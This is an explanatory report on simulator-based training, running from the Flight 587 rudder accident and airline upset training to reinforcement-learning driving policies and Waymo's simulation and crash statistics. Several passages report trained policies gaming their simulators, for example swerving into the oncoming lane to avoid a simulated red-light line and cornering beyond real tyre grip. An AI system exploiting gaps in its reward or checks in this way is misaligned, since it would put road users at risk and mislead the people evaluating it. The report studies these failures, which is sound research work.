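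In December 2002, investigators put six pilots through the exercise, starting each roll at about 240 knots, close to the speed of Flight 587. On the first attempt, all six turned the wheel fully and added rudder. Three stopped the roll before 90 degrees, and the others reached 108 to 114 degrees. The pilots then tried four prescribed recoveries, ranging from partial wheel with no rudder to full wheel with full rudder. The average maximum bank for each was between 104 and 107 degrees. In this simulator, full rudder made almost no difference to how far the aircraft rolled and did no damage. Two of the six pilots judged full wheel and full rudder the worst method because it might lead them to overcontrol the aircraft.

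The simulator also left out the sensations and consequences that might have discouraged them. It could not reproduce the sideways forces a pilot would feel, and nothing in the exercise represented a fin close to breaking. At 240 knots, the real pedals should stop after turning through 7.9 degrees, but the simulator's pedals moved between 10.3 and 18.9 degrees when the pilots made full inputs. Some pilots did not notice passing a stop.

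The simulated wake was unrealistic. In reports that pilots of large airliners filed between 1988 and 1999, wakes usually caused a bank of 30 degrees or less and never more than 60. The NTSB knew of no accident in which a wake had caused the pilots of an aircraft as heavy as the A300 to lose control.

The evidence is mixed on whether the exercise caused the first officer's reaction. He took the programme's simulator sessions four times between November 1997 and December 2000. But a captain who flew with him earlier in 1997 remembered him pushing the rudder pedals rapidly from side to side after a wake encounter in a Boeing 727. When the captain objected, the first officer insisted that the AAMP had taught him to do it. By then he had attended only the classroom part of the programme, so the simulator cannot have created the habit, though it may have reinforced it. The board concluded only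 that the exercise "could have" given him an exaggerated view of wakes.

### The airline's case and the manufacturer's

Airbus and American each blamed the other for its part in the accident, and AIN's *NTSB report AA 587 spreads blame* (2007) reports that they had been at odds for some time.

American's strongest evidence concerned the pedals. Airliners differ in how they limit rudder movement at high speed. On the older A300B2 and B4, the pedals kept their full travel, but each inch moved the rudder less than at low speed. On the A300-600, each inch moved the rudder as far as at low speed, but the pedals stopped sooner. Airbus had also made the pedals lighter to press.

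| Aircraft at 250 knots | Force for full rudder | Pedal travel | Rudder movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airbus A300B2/B4 | 125 lb | 4.0 in | 9.3° |
| Airbus A300-600 | 32 lb | 1.2 in | 9.3° |
| Airbus A320 | 36 lb | 1.1 in | 8.3° |
| Boeing 767 | 80 lb | 3.6 in | 8.0° |

A pilot has to push with 22 pounds before an A300-600 pedal moves, and another 10 pounds gives full rudder. The manager responsible for American's A300 training standards testified that he had not known the pedal travel shrank with speed. He also testified that most pilots assumed the rudder limiter would protect the aircraft's structure. The limiter protects against one full rudder input but not against repeated reversals, which the certification rules did not cover.

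The accident record gives this argument some support. By February 2004, pedal inputs had taken the fin past its limit load six times on the A300-600 and the similar A310, and never on the A300B2/B4. Given the hours each type had flown, if the designs were equally prone to this, there would be about a 6% chance of all six events occurring on the newer aircraft. However, the A320's pedals are almost as light, and it had no such event in 32.7 million hours, so sensitive pedals alone cannot explain the events.

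Airbus put more weight on the training. Its chief test pilot wrote in June 1997 that training simulators were "particularly inaccurate for large sideslip angles" and that pilots might draw the wrong conclusions from using the rudder in them. Two months later, Airbus, Boeing and the FAA jointly told American that its course was excellent but overemphasised the rudder. After the crash, Airbus calculated that the first officer had applied up to 140 pounds of force to the pedal when about 30 would have been enough, which suggests that he would have overpowered heavier pedals too. According to the NTSB, he may instead have thought he was using only a third of the rudder, because the pedal stopped after about 30% of the travel he had felt during the check on the ground.

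American replied that it had always taught pilots to use small, smooth rudder inputs together with the wheel, never "rudder first" or "rudder only". In a training video that supports this, the instructor warns that jamming in full rudder is how to enter a spin. But in May 1997 one of American's managers had warned his superiors that the training was flawed, and that practising in simulators that did not behave like the aircraft was likely to give pilots false confidence.

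The board's members also disagreed about how to divide the blame. Learmount's *Accident investigation needs an atmosphere of calm to be effective* quotes an objection, apparently from board member Carmody, that the findings played down the programme's effect on the pilot's actions. After the accident, American stopped presenting the exercise as a wake encounter. Instructors now put the simulator into an upset, freeze it to discuss the situation, and then give pilots working controls.

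### Why stalls and upsets are hard to simulate

A wing produces lift as long as air follows its upper surface. If the angle at which the wing meets the air, called the angle of attack, becomes too steep, the air separates from the surface and the wing stalls. The separated flow is unsteady. Air may separate from one wing before the other, which rolls the aircraft, and the lift depends on how quickly the angle is changing as well as on the angle itself. A conventional training simulator looks up the forces in tables, which give the same force for a given angle and speed however quickly the angle is changing.

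The tables also cover only a limited range of conditions. Suppose that test flights covered angles of attack up to 12 degrees, over which a wing's lift coefficient rose steadily from 0 to 1.2. Extending the line gives 1.8 at 18 degrees, but a real wing that stalled at 14 degrees might produce only 0.9. A pilot who pulls up to 18 degrees in the simulator therefore gets twice the lift the real wing would produce. The simulated aircraft climbs, and the pilot learns to raise the nose in a stall, when recovery requires lowering it.

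Flight data that could correct such errors are scarce because collecting them is dangerous. The FAA approves simulators by comparing them with recordings from test flights, but manufacturers had supplied none for the extreme attitudes in upset training. The FAA therefore could not check how simulators reproduced those manoeuvres, and it left each airline to judge whether its simulators were adequate. American did not teach full stalls because its simulators could not reproduce them.

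The airline maintained that its roll exercises stayed within valid data. This may well be true, because bank angle alone does not determine how air flows over an aircraft. An A300 banked at 90 degrees can have an ordinary angle of attack and little sideslip, in which case the tables remain accurate. The exercise's most misleading feature was a line of programming that disconnected the controls, which better aerodynamic data would not have corrected.

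### The 2019 requirement

The FAA was slow to require upset training. When the NTSB adopted the Flight 587 report in 2004, it also downgraded its rating of the FAA's response to a 1996 recommendation, apparently the one on upset training, to unacceptable. In 2010, after a commuter aircraft stalled and crashed near Buffalo, Congress passed a law directing the FAA to finish new training rules. The FAA's *Qualification, Service, and Use of Crewmembers and Aircraft Dispatchers* (2013), published on the twelfth anniversary of the Flight 587 crash, requires airline pilots to train in preventing and recovering from stalls and upsets. The Flight Safety Foundation gives 2019 as the final date for airlines to comply.

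Simulators needed new standards before they could support this training. The FAA's *Flight Simulation Training Device Qualification Standards* (2016), published on 30 March, added requirements for full stalls, upsets, icing, gusting crosswinds and bounced landings. For full stalls, the simulator needs a model that extends past the stall warning, where older training usually stopped. The FAA's *FSTD Directive No. 2* (2016) applied the standards to existing simulators. Since 12 March 2019, airlines have been allowed to use a simulator for these tasks only if the FAA has evaluated it for them.

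According to a correction by the FAA (2016), upset exercises must also stay within the simulator's validation envelope, the range of conditions in which data support its model. American's exercise weakened the simulated controls to force an upset while the pilot was flying, a practice the standards discourage. The extended models are still inexact. A stall model can represent a typical stall for a type of aircraft, but two real stalls may differ.

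### Whether simulator-trained pilots recover better

Researchers cannot risk airline passengers' lives to test upset training, so they have tested pilots in smaller aircraft. In a NASA-sponsored experiment published in 2002, Valerie Gawron compared 40 newly hired airline pilots in five groups of eight. The groups differed in aerobatic experience and in whether the pilots had trained for upsets in a simulator, in flight or not at all. Each pilot then faced a series of upsets in a Learjet whose computers could imitate another aircraft. The groups did not differ significantly in how well they recovered. All 40 pilots recovered from windshear, a sudden change in the wind that airlines already trained for, but many handled icing stalls and nose-high upsets poorly. With only eight pilots in each group, the experiment could have missed a small or moderate benefit from training.

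In 2009, Richard Leland and colleagues reported more encouraging results from a later FAA-funded experiment. One group trained with a desktop flight simulator program and another in a centrifuge that reproduced the forces of flight. Both groups and an untrained one then recovered from upsets in a Decathlon, a light aerobatic aircraft. The trained pilots generally did better than the untrained ones, and the two trained groups differed much less from each other. This suggests that a fairly crude simulator can teach pilots the sequence of recovery actions, provided that the sequence taught is correct. The experiment provides little evidence about airliners, which have heavy rudder loads and delayed roll that a Decathlon lacks.

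The evidence from airline service is only anecdotal so far. US jet crews reported 33 upsets over six months in 1995, most of them caused by wakes, and used the rudder in 11. One captain recovered successfully with full rudder and credited his training. The Flight Safety Foundation reports that the FAA hopes for fewer loss-of-control accidents, but these, like mid-air collisions, are too rare to show an improvement quickly.

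### Pilots and trained policies

Pilots and reinforcement learning policies both learn from the consequences that the simulator includes. A policy rewarded for levelling the wings quickly in American's exercise might also hold full rudder, since the exercise had no penalty for doing so, either while the controls were blocked or after they returned. Similarly, Shi and colleagues' humanoid robot braced with straight arms because its simulator left out damage to the joints. For an aircraft policy, engineers could calculate the load on the fin and train the policy to keep it below a limit, or they could prevent rapid rudder reversals.

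Exaggerated danger can also mislead both pilots and policies. Every wake in the exercise led to an extreme roll. When training a policy, engineers can correct for such exaggeration by reweighting, as they do when they test ACAS X. An instructor can tell pilots that the exercise is exaggerated, but cannot measure how much weight they give the warning.

A policy learns very differently from a pilot and gets far more practice. The first officer had four simulator sessions in the programme, along with lectures, manuals and years of flying. He probably believed that the wake was throwing the aircraft about, when his own inputs were doing it. A policy can act without such an explanation, but one with a memory, like the one Peng and colleagues trained to push a puck, infers hidden conditions from recent movements. If its training included wakes that overpower the controls, it might mistake the effects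 of its own actions for such a wake. No one appears to have tested this on an aircraft policy.

Words can correct a pilot more easily than a policy. The industry's revised training guide of 2004 included the advice that no situation requires rapid full control movements from one side to the other. A pilot can apply that advice on the next flight, while a policy would need retraining or a limit on its commands. But engineers can test a policy in thousands of simulated wakes before it flies and look for repeated rudder reversals. By contrast, the captain who saw the first officer make such reversals in 1997 did not report them, and investigators heard about them only after the crash.

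## Driving policies trained on simulated crashes

Car crashes are much more common than mid-air collisions, but a policy can still learn from a very large amount of good driving and see almost no crashes. Developers therefore let driving policies crash in simulated traffic, as they do with drones and walking robots. The simulator seldom has to model physics as difficult as an aircraft stalling or a robot falling, because braking or steering early, within the grip of the tyres, usually prevents a crash. How other people drive, walk and react is harder to simulate.

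### What recordings of good driving leave out

The simplest way to train a driving policy is imitation learning, in which a network learns to choose the action a human driver chose in the same situation. Recordings of human driving are plentiful, but they contain few crashes. *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner et al., 2025) cites one police-reported crash per 829,000 km for US drivers, and as many as one per 24,800 km in San Francisco. *Imitation Is Not Enough* (Lu, Fu et al., 2022) trained policies on more than 100,000 miles (160,000 km) of driving in San Francisco. At those rates, that much driving would include between zero and six crashes.

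Imitation also does not specifically penalize collisions. Steering 30 centimetres to one side of the recorded path counts as the same error on an empty road as beside a parked van.

Small errors also build up. At 15 metres per second, a car pointing one degree off course drifts about a metre sideways in four seconds. Good drivers are rarely that far out of position, so the recordings contain few examples of how to recover, and the policy's next action is likely to be worse.

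In closed-loop simulation, the surroundings respond to what the policy does. If the car drifts towards the kerb, it reaches it, and the training program can penalise the result. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) compares two policies in one simulated scene where a car ahead slows to a stop. The policy trained by imitation keeps going straight and hits the car, while the same network trained in closed-loop simulation slows down and then steers around it.

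### Waymo's mixture of imitation and penalties

Lu and colleagues, most of them at the driverless-taxi developer Waymo, combined the two methods. Their training program looks for the policy $\pi$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t,a_t)\right] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}\left[\log \pi(a\mid s)\right].$$

The first term is the usual discounted reward, earned in simulation. The second is larger when the policy gives a high probability to the actions $a$ that human drivers took in the recorded situations $D$. The policy therefore learns to copy human drivers in situations like those recorded, and relies on the reward elsewhere.

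The reward only has to cover safety, because imitation takes care of ordinary driving. Its collision part is

$$R_{\text{collision}} = \min(d - 1,\, 0),$$

where $d$ is the distance in metres to the nearest other vehicle. Passing 40 centimetres from a car costs 0.6 and touching it costs 1, so the policy can learn from near misses as well as crashes. A similar term penalises leaving the road. In the researchers' tests, these graded penalties led to fewer failures than a fixed penalty for each collision or departure from the road.

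Lu and colleagues also trained a classifier to predict which ten-second recordings would end in a collision or near miss if one of Waymo's planners drove them again in simulation. All the methods did best when trained on the most difficult tenth of the recordings. In the results below, a failure means at least one collision or departure from the road within ten seconds.

| Training method | Failures, hardest 1% of scenes | Failures, all scenes | Distance driven, compared with the human |
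|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of recordings | 5.8% | 3.6% | 98% |
| Imitation practised in closed-loop simulation | 4.2% | 2.5% | 97% |
| Penalties only | 4.3% | 5.6% | 71% |
| Imitation and penalties | 2.6% | 2.8% | 88% |

On the hardest scenes, the combined method had 38% fewer failures than the better imitation method, but across all scenes it did no better. It also drove less far, which itself reduces the chance of a collision. The original reward did not include progress. Adding a small reward for progress made the car drive farther without making it much less safe.

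None of these policies was close to roadworthy. A failure in 2.8% of ten-second scenes is about one every six minutes. But some failures came from the simulator, in which other road users repeated their recorded movements whatever the policy did. If the policy slowed down where the human driver had not, the car behind drove into it. The researchers examined 40 failures of the combined method and found 15 such collisions, compared with 6 in 40 for the better imitation method. Lu and colleagues ran the whole study in simulation and suggested, as a next step, simulating road users that react.

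### GIGAFLOW and self-play

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues at Apple built GIGAFLOW, a simulator in which every road user reacts to the others. It uses self-play, in which a policy trains against copies of itself. One network of six million parameters controls every moving car, lorry, cyclist and pedestrian, and learns from all their experience without recordings of people.

The simulator runs 38,400 worlds at once, with up to 150 road users in each. Its eight maps have only 136 km of road in total, but the program stretches, skews and flips them at random. A full training run covers 1.6 billion km, or about 9,500 years of driving. It takes under ten days on one machine with eight graphics processors and costs under \$8,000, based on the researchers' estimate of less than \$5 per million km.

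Each road user gains reward for reaching its destination and loses reward for collisions, leaving the road, running red lights and harsh acceleration, with larger penalties for faster collisions. The program draws new weights for these terms for every road user, which produces cautious drivers, drivers who run red lights and a few who drive against the traffic. Each copy of the policy receives its own weights as input but not those of other road users, so it has to allow for neighbours that may behave badly.

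*What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen, 2026) uses its own version of this reward. Reaching a waypoint adds 0.25, and hitting another vehicle at $v$ metres per second subtracts $C(1 + 0.1v)$, with $C$ drawn at random between 0 and 1. A driver with $C = 0.05$ loses only 0.1 for a crash at 10 metres per second, so it will accept the crash if that gets it to the waypoint. A driver with $C = 1$ loses 2 for the same crash, which also ends its run.

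GIGAFLOW also varies the vehicles, which are 0.8 to 7 metres long and respond to throttle and steering anywhere from a fifth less to a quarter more than normal. Up to 5% of drivers sometimes fail to see other vehicles, and up to 10% brake hard for no reason. The policy learns from sharing the road with these drivers, but not from their own actions.

As the policy improves, most of its experience becomes uneventful, which caused the Atari agents in earlier research to forget their disasters. GIGAFLOW discards about 80% of the experience and keeps the moments when an action turned out clearly better or worse than predicted. Each update then contains a larger share of difficult situations, and training runs more than twice as fast.

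### Seventeen years without an incident

In a long simulated test, the finished policy averaged more than 3 million km, or 17.5 years of driving, between incidents. US drivers average less than a third of that distance between police-reported crashes, but the two figures are not comparable. For this test, the researchers reduced random errors in the vehicles' movements, let the policy act more often and set every driver to put safety first. The other drivers were copies of the same policy, and it received their vehicles' positions directly instead of having to detect them with a camera.

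The policy also beat the best specialised policies on three outside benchmarks, CARLA, nuPlan and Waymax, without training on any of them. Waymax starts from real recorded traffic and controls the other cars with simple rules. The policy had 187 collisions in 44,097 eight-second Waymax scenes. The researchers reviewed them all and judged that in 78 the car was already touching something when the scene began, that 104 were unavoidable, often because another car swerved into it, and that 5 were the policy's fault.

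Without the 78 faulty starts, the rate is one collision for every 54 minutes of driving. The benchmark scenes' heavier-than-average traffic and the rule-based cars' mistakes explain part of the contrast with 17.5 years. Even so, the same policy can look almost perfect or quite accident-prone depending on the other cars in the simulation.

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues did their work on GIGAFLOW "entirely in simulation". They write that nobody should make claims about the physical world until the policy has crossed the gap between simulation and reality.

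### Reproducing self-play elsewhere

Sisask and colleagues want to put a self-play policy on a real car in Tartu, Estonia, and have trained policies on a detailed map of the city. On CARLA's standard test routes, their two policies scored 30 and 29 out of 100, while GIGAFLOW scored 93. Their networks were about a tenth of the size of GIGAFLOW's and were trained on far less driving, 57 years for one and 630 for the other, so the lower scores do not refute GIGAFLOW's result.

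Their failures show how easily a policy exploits a traffic simulator. In early versions, cars took sharp bends faster than real tyres would allow, until the researchers limited the available friction. The simulator represented each red light as a line across the lane entering the junction, and the policy sometimes swung into the oncoming lane to avoid the line. This manoeuvre accounted for about 16% of the 110 red-light violations the researchers inspected. In most of the others, the car had already crossed the line when the light changed. CARLA penalised this, although the training had not.

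The policies needed randomization even to transfer from one simulator to another. The researchers multiplied every steering and acceleration command by a hidden factor between 0.9 and 1.1. Without this variation, the policies steered too much or too little in CARLA and made no meaningful progress.

Self-play may not always outperform single-car training. *DriveZero* (2026) finds that self-play has no consistent advantage across six closed-loop tests over training a single car among recorded and rule-based traffic. By contrast, *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* reports that self-play scored 3.1 points higher than single-car training and 14.6 points higher than imitation on a benchmark that required adapting the network to realistic images. The two projects train and score their policies differently, so the disagreement remains unresolved.

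### Making crashes frequent without distorting their rate

The developers of ACAS X used importance sampling to deal with the rarity of near-collisions, simulating dangerous events more often and giving each one less weight. *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2023) applied the same method to traffic, where a crash may depend on a long series of decisions by several drivers.

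Suppose $P(u_k \mid s_k)$ is the probability that the surrounding drivers make the manoeuvres $u_k$ in situation $s_k$ in natural traffic, and $q(u_k \mid s_k)$ is the probability in the modified test. The weight of a whole test run $x$ is the product over all its steps,

$$W(x) = \prod_{k} \frac{P(u_k \mid s_k)}{q(u_k \mid s_k)},$$

and the estimated crash rate is the sum of the weights of the runs that ended in a crash, divided by the total number of runs.

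Suppose a nearby driver cuts in front of the car once in 10,000 runs, and the car crashes after one in 50 cut-ins and never otherwise. The true crash rate is then 2 in a million. The modified test makes the driver cut in once in 10 runs.

| Expected in 10,000 runs | Natural traffic | Modified test |
|---|---|---|
| Cut-ins | 1 | 1,000 |
| Crashes | 0.02 | 20 |
| Weight of each crash | 1 | 0.0001 / 0.1 = 0.001 |
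| Sum of weights | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Estimated crash rate | 2 in a million | 2 in a million |

Both tests estimate the crash rate correctly on average, but 10,000 runs in natural traffic would almost certainly produce no crashes and an estimate of zero. Seeing 20 crashes would take about 10 million runs. Without the weights, the modified test would give a crash rate 1,000 times too high.

The modified test must still allow every manoeuvre that can lead to a crash. If drivers in the test never brake suddenly, no weighting of the results can account for the crashes that sudden braking causes. If they brake suddenly less often than in natural traffic, most batches of runs will miss such crashes, and the few that occur will have very large weights. The difficult part is therefore choosing which driver should do something dangerous, and when.

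Feng and colleagues trained a neural network to make that choice. Crashes were also rare in its training data, so they removed every moment when a crash was not possible in the near term and joined up the rest. In a preliminary exercise, where the network only had to cause crashes, this removed 99.3% of the steps. The network learned the task, while one trained on all the data did not.

In a simulation of a two-lane highway, the finished test environment raised the crash rate about 20,000-fold, from 1.6 in 10 million runs to 3.2 in 1,000. After weighting, the estimates matched those from natural traffic, including the proportion of each type of crash. Reaching a 30% margin of error took about 91,000 runs instead of 190 million.

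Feng and colleagues used this exaggerated traffic only for testing and left training on it to future work. The truck developer PlusAI does train on exaggerated traffic, for instance by ordering 60% of the simulated drivers to change lanes at once (*Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). The company does not say whether it corrects for the excess caution that such training can produce. A separate safety layer checks the policy's plans for collisions before the truck follows them.

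### A real car among virtual traffic

Feng and colleagues then tested a real Lincoln MKZ running Autoware, an open-source driving system. The car drove on a 4 km highway track and an urban test track, while a simulator surrounded it with virtual cars that followed its real movements. Autoware responded to the virtual cars as if they were real traffic, and the car could collide with them without damage.

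The margin of error fell to 30% after 156 tests on the highway track and 117 on the urban one. The researchers calculate that reaching the same margin in natural traffic would have taken about 25 million and 21 million tests, respectively.

The tests by Feng and colleagues are good evidence that a real car, with its actual brakes, steering and delays, can take part in accelerated testing. They don't show that crash avoidance learned in simulation transfers, because the researchers tested an existing driving system and did not train one. The estimated crash rate also depends on their model of natural traffic, which they built from recorded driving. The tests did not cover weather or other conditions beyond traffic and road layout.

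### Small robots on real tracks

Most direct comparisons of randomized and plain training on real vehicles use very small vehicles. Kalapos, Gór and colleagues (2020), in *Sim-to-real reinforcement learning applied to end-to-end vehicle control*, trained two versions of a policy for a Duckiebot, a small two-wheeled robot that uses a camera to drive on model roads. They trained one version with varied lighting, textures, camera settings, vehicle dynamics and road layouts, and the other without this variation. Each version then drove six runs of up to a minute on a real track.

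| Average over six runs | Randomized training | Plain training |
|---|---|---|
| Time on the road in simulation | 60 s | 60 s |
| Time on the road in reality | 54 s | 45 s |
| Real distance, both lanes | 15.6 m | 11.4 m |
| Real distance in the correct lane | 7.0 m | 8.4 m |

Both policies were perfect by the first measure in simulation, so they differed on it only on the real track. The randomized policy stayed on the road longer there, but it drove more than half of its distance in the oncoming lane, which on a real road could be more dangerous than driving off the edge. Six runs at about 0.3 metres per second, slower than walking pace, are also weak evidence of how a car would perform. Kalapos and colleagues trained another policy to keep its distance from a slower robot ahead, but these real-track figures are for lane following alone.

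*Transferring Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies for Autonomous Driving using Sim-to-Real* (2022) tested several levels of randomization on the same kind of robot. Among the policies trained with other robots on the road, the one without randomization scored best in simulation and worst in reality. Medium randomization worked better than high randomization, which made the policy more conservative. Potential crashes were more frequent on the real track than in simulation, and the randomized policies changed lanes much more often there, perhaps to avoid them.

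*Imitation Learning for Generalizable Self-driving Policy with Sim-to-real Transfer* (2022) reports that agents trained in a plain simulator could not follow a real Duckietown lane until the researchers added randomization or translated between simulated and real images. *Robust Reinforcement Learning-based Autonomous Driving Agent for Simulation and Real World* (2020) describes an attempt to move driving agents from simulators to the real world without a severe loss of performance, and states that there was no common solution to this problem for driving.

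### Towards full-size vehicles

There is less evidence from full-size vehicles, and some of it is weaker than it sounds. *Heterogeneous Self-Play for Realistic Highway Traffic Simulation* (2026) reports zero-shot transfer to "real-world" highway scenes, but the test used 512 ten-second scenes from a dataset of recorded traffic rather than a physical vehicle. PlusAI claims that its system's safety is "moving beyond human capability" but gives no road-test figures to support this. However, the survey *How Simulation Helps Autonomous Driving* (2023) describes a project that used randomization to prepare policies for high-speed driving and then transferred them to real vehicles.

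*Sim2Real-AD* (2026) presents a method for putting simulation-trained policies on a real vehicle. When the researchers replaced the simulator's exact overhead view of the road with a degraded one during training, the collision rate fell sharply for one of the three algorithms they tested, to between 0.31 and 0.48. The policy was driving more cautiously and covering much shorter distances in each run, but it had not become much better at avoiding danger, so collisions per kilometre would have been a fairer measure.

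### Simulated people

Engineers can measure a car's brakes and steering without putting anyone at risk, but people's reactions to a driving policy are harder to measure because they depend on what the policy does. A recording of human driving shows how other drivers responded to what that person did, but not how they would have responded to a different manoeuvre.

Replayed road users avoid the problem of inventing behaviour, but they cannot react at all. Rule-based drivers react too reliably. Many simulators use the Intelligent Driver Model, in which a car accelerates at

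$$\frac{dv}{dt} = a\left(1 - \left(\frac{v}{v_0}\right)^{4} - \left(\frac{s^*}{s}\right)^{2}\right),$$

where $v$ is its speed, $v_0$ its desired speed, $a$ its normal acceleration, $s$ the gap to the car ahead and $s^*$ the gap it needs for safety. Suppose a policy cuts in and leaves half of that gap in front of a car travelling at its desired speed. The equation gives $-4a$, or hard braking at 6 metres per second squared if $a$ is 1.5, and the simulated driver begins at once. A real driver travelling at 30 metres per second who takes a second to react covers 30 metres before braking. A policy that trains among such attentive drivers can learn that cutting in closely is safe.

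Self-play produces livelier traffic, but copies of one policy may settle on habits that people don't share. *SPACeR* (2025) calls this divergence from human behaviour one of the main obstacles to using self-play policies on real roads, and *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) also calls it a key challenge. A similar problem appeared in drone racing, where a policy trained against similar opponents crashed in every real race against an erratic one. In CARLA, Sisask and colleagues' policy sometimes pulled out to pass a car and met another coming the other way. Both stopped in time, but neither made way for the other, so they stayed there.

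GIGAFLOW's varied drivers should make its policy less dependent on any one driving habit. The policy learned without human data, yet it outperformed several systems trained on recordings in a test of how realistically simulated road users move. Randomizing drivers still covers only what the designers thought to vary, as with friction or mass. GIGAFLOW includes drivers who don't look and drivers who brake for no reason, but none who wave another driver through and then change their mind.

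*Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) reports that a policy trained by self-play on 100 maps collided in 34.6% of its tests among rule-based traffic. Adding 30 minutes of human driving to guide the training reduced this to 22.4%. Three hours of human driving worked less well than 30 minutes. Self-play on 50,000 maps with no human data produced a collision rate of 7.6%.

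An accurate model of today's drivers may become inaccurate once driverless cars are common. PlusAI points out that a cautious driver can be rear-ended after doing something legal but unexpected. People may also learn that driverless cars always give way and start stepping out in front of them. Developers can observe such changes only where driverless cars already share the road with the public, as Waymo's do.

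## Waymo's simulated hazards and its record on public roads

The real-world trials of robots and drones described so far rarely involved more than a few hundred attempts. By August 2026, the driverless taxis of Waymo, which is owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, had covered more than 200 million miles (about 320 million km) with nobody at the wheel, according to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026). That is enough driving to measure the rate of ordinary crashes well, but too little to establish the rate of deaths. Waymo also trains and tests its software in simulation, but its record is only partial evidence that simulated crash avoidance works on real roads, because many other things also help the cars avoid crashes.

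### Tests on reconstructed and staged conflicts

In *Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes within an Autonomous Vehicle Operating Domain* (2021), Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues simulated 72 fatal crashes that had happened in Chandler, Arizona, between 2008 and 2017. They then reran each crash with Waymo's software in place of one of the human drivers.

In 52 runs, the software replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and it avoided every crash. This result is fairly easy to achieve, because software that stops at red lights and keeps to the speed limit will not start most of these conflicts. In the other 39 runs, the software replaced the driver who was responding to someone else's mistake. It avoided the crash in 82% of those runs and made it less severe in another 10%. The outcome did not change in the remaining 8%, mostly because another vehicle hit the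 software's car from behind.

The study tested finished software, and the researchers did not use the reconstructions to train it. Every reconstruction is of a crash that people had, so the test cannot find situations that people handle easily but the software handles badly.

*Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano et al., 2022) describes a broader programme. Some of its scenarios begin on a closed test track, where staff stage a conflict and record it with a car's sensors. Others come from recordings of public roads or from synthetic sensor data. Engineers run the software in simulations of all these scenarios and compare the software's collisions and likely injuries with those of a modelled human driver who is sober and already looking at the hazard. This is a harder standard than the average driver, because people sometimes drive drunk or look at their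 phones.

Starting the simulation from recorded sensor data removes one source of the reality gap, but the car's evasive manoeuvre is still simulated. The programme covers conflicts that another road user starts, such as a driver pulling out without looking. Waymo's 2026 recalls concerned floodwater and closed freeway lanes, which could endanger the car without a mistake by another road user.

### The World Model

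In February 2026, Waymo announced the Waymo World Model, a learned simulator that can produce hazards Waymo's cars have never encountered. Waymo adapted it from Genie 3, a Google DeepMind network that was trained on a very large and varied collection of videos and generates interactive three-dimensional scenes. Waymo trained the network further to produce the kinds of data its cars receive, including camera images and distance measurements from lidar, a laser-based sensor.

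Engineers can control a simulated scene by making the car take a different route from the recorded one, by changing the road layout and the behaviour of other road users, or by describing a scene in words. One demonstration starts as a replay of a real encounter with a car going the wrong way, then switches to generated images as Waymo's car evades it. When a new route leaves the part of the street that the cameras recorded, older methods that reconstruct a scene from recordings break down, but the World Model fills in what is missing.

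The design helps because recordings of careful driving contain few disasters. Waymo's own recordings may include no tornadoes, but the videos used to train Genie 3 probably include some. Waymo's demonstrations show a tornado, a fire, an elephant, and a flooded suburban cul-de-sac with furniture floating in it.

Videos show what a flood looks like but less about what it does to a particular car, and a network can generate a convincing picture of deep water without representing how the water lifts the car. Waymo also says it transfers knowledge from two-dimensional video into lidar output, so the simulated lidar is partly an extrapolation for hazards its fleet has seldom recorded. Smooth water can reflect a laser beam away from the sensor, a problem similar to the one posed by the glass door that misled Sadeghi and Levine's drone. The announcement includes demonstrations but no measurements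 of how closely generated hazards match real ones.

### Which simulations train the software

Engineers can use a simulated flood to train the software, or to test a finished version and decide whether to release it. The two uses give different protection, because training on a flood doesn't prove that the software has learned to handle it, and a test has no effect unless someone acts on the result.

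The February announcement is vague about whether Waymo uses simulated rare events to train its software or to test it. Waymo writes that simulating these events prepares the software for them, which could mean either, and creates "a more rigorous safety benchmark", which is a test. The company also describes one use that is clearly a test, in which it replays an encounter to see whether the car could safely have driven on instead of yielding.

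In August, Waymo said that it uses simulation to test, validate and improve its software, and that closed-loop simulation, where the surrounding traffic reacts, makes reinforcement learning possible. These statements are about simulation in general, not any particular hazard. Lu and colleagues trained a driving policy on simulated collisions but never tested it on a road.

Waymo also runs a network called the Critic, which looks for bad driving in millions of real miles a week and in tens of billions of simulated ones. It checks for unsafe or illegal manoeuvres and uncomfortable braking. The Critic evaluates the driving software, which Waymo says would otherwise risk "grading its own homework". Its findings go to engineers, who concentrate on the hardest cases, so a simulated failure can lead to a software change even if that scene was never used in training.

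On the road, a separate onboard system checks every path the driving software proposes against physical limits and traffic laws. Waymo calls it a "hard backstop" against paths that break a limit or risk a collision. It resembles the backup policy that Hsu and colleagues gave their indoor robot. The check is partly learned, by methods that include reinforcement learning, so it may share some blind spots with the driving software. It also can't block a dangerous path unless it detects the danger. A path through a row of cones or into standing water might not cross any solid object, so a system that checked mainly for collisions would allow it.

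### Crashes compared with human drivers

The strongest independent evidence on Waymo's crash rate comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which US car insurers fund. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers in the same areas and years.

US law requires reports of crashes involving automated vehicles, including minor ones, while the records for human drivers contain only crashes reported to the police. Teoh and colleagues therefore read the descriptions of crashes involving driverless vehicles and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one. Across all the highly automated vehicles in the data, they put 22% of the crashes in the "reportable" or "maybe" category. They then divided the number of crashes by the miles driven.

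Waymo's rate of police-reportable crashes was 68% below the human rate. Its cars ran into the back of another vehicle 91% less often and were hit from behind 40% less often. The last figure is reassuring, because a common worry about cautious driverless cars is that they brake unexpectedly and get hit from behind. Such crashes still make up nearly twice as large a share of Waymo's crashes as of human drivers' crashes, because they occur at 60% of the human rate, compared with 32% for crashes overall.

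Sorting crashes by hand requires judgement, and Waymo supplied some of the mileage data, but sorting errors are unlikely to explain the whole difference. If about 22% of Waymo's driverless crashes are also reportable, that share would have to rise to roughly 69% before the two rates were equal. The comparison may even be somewhat unfair to Waymo, because human drivers do not report every crash that a reasonable person would.

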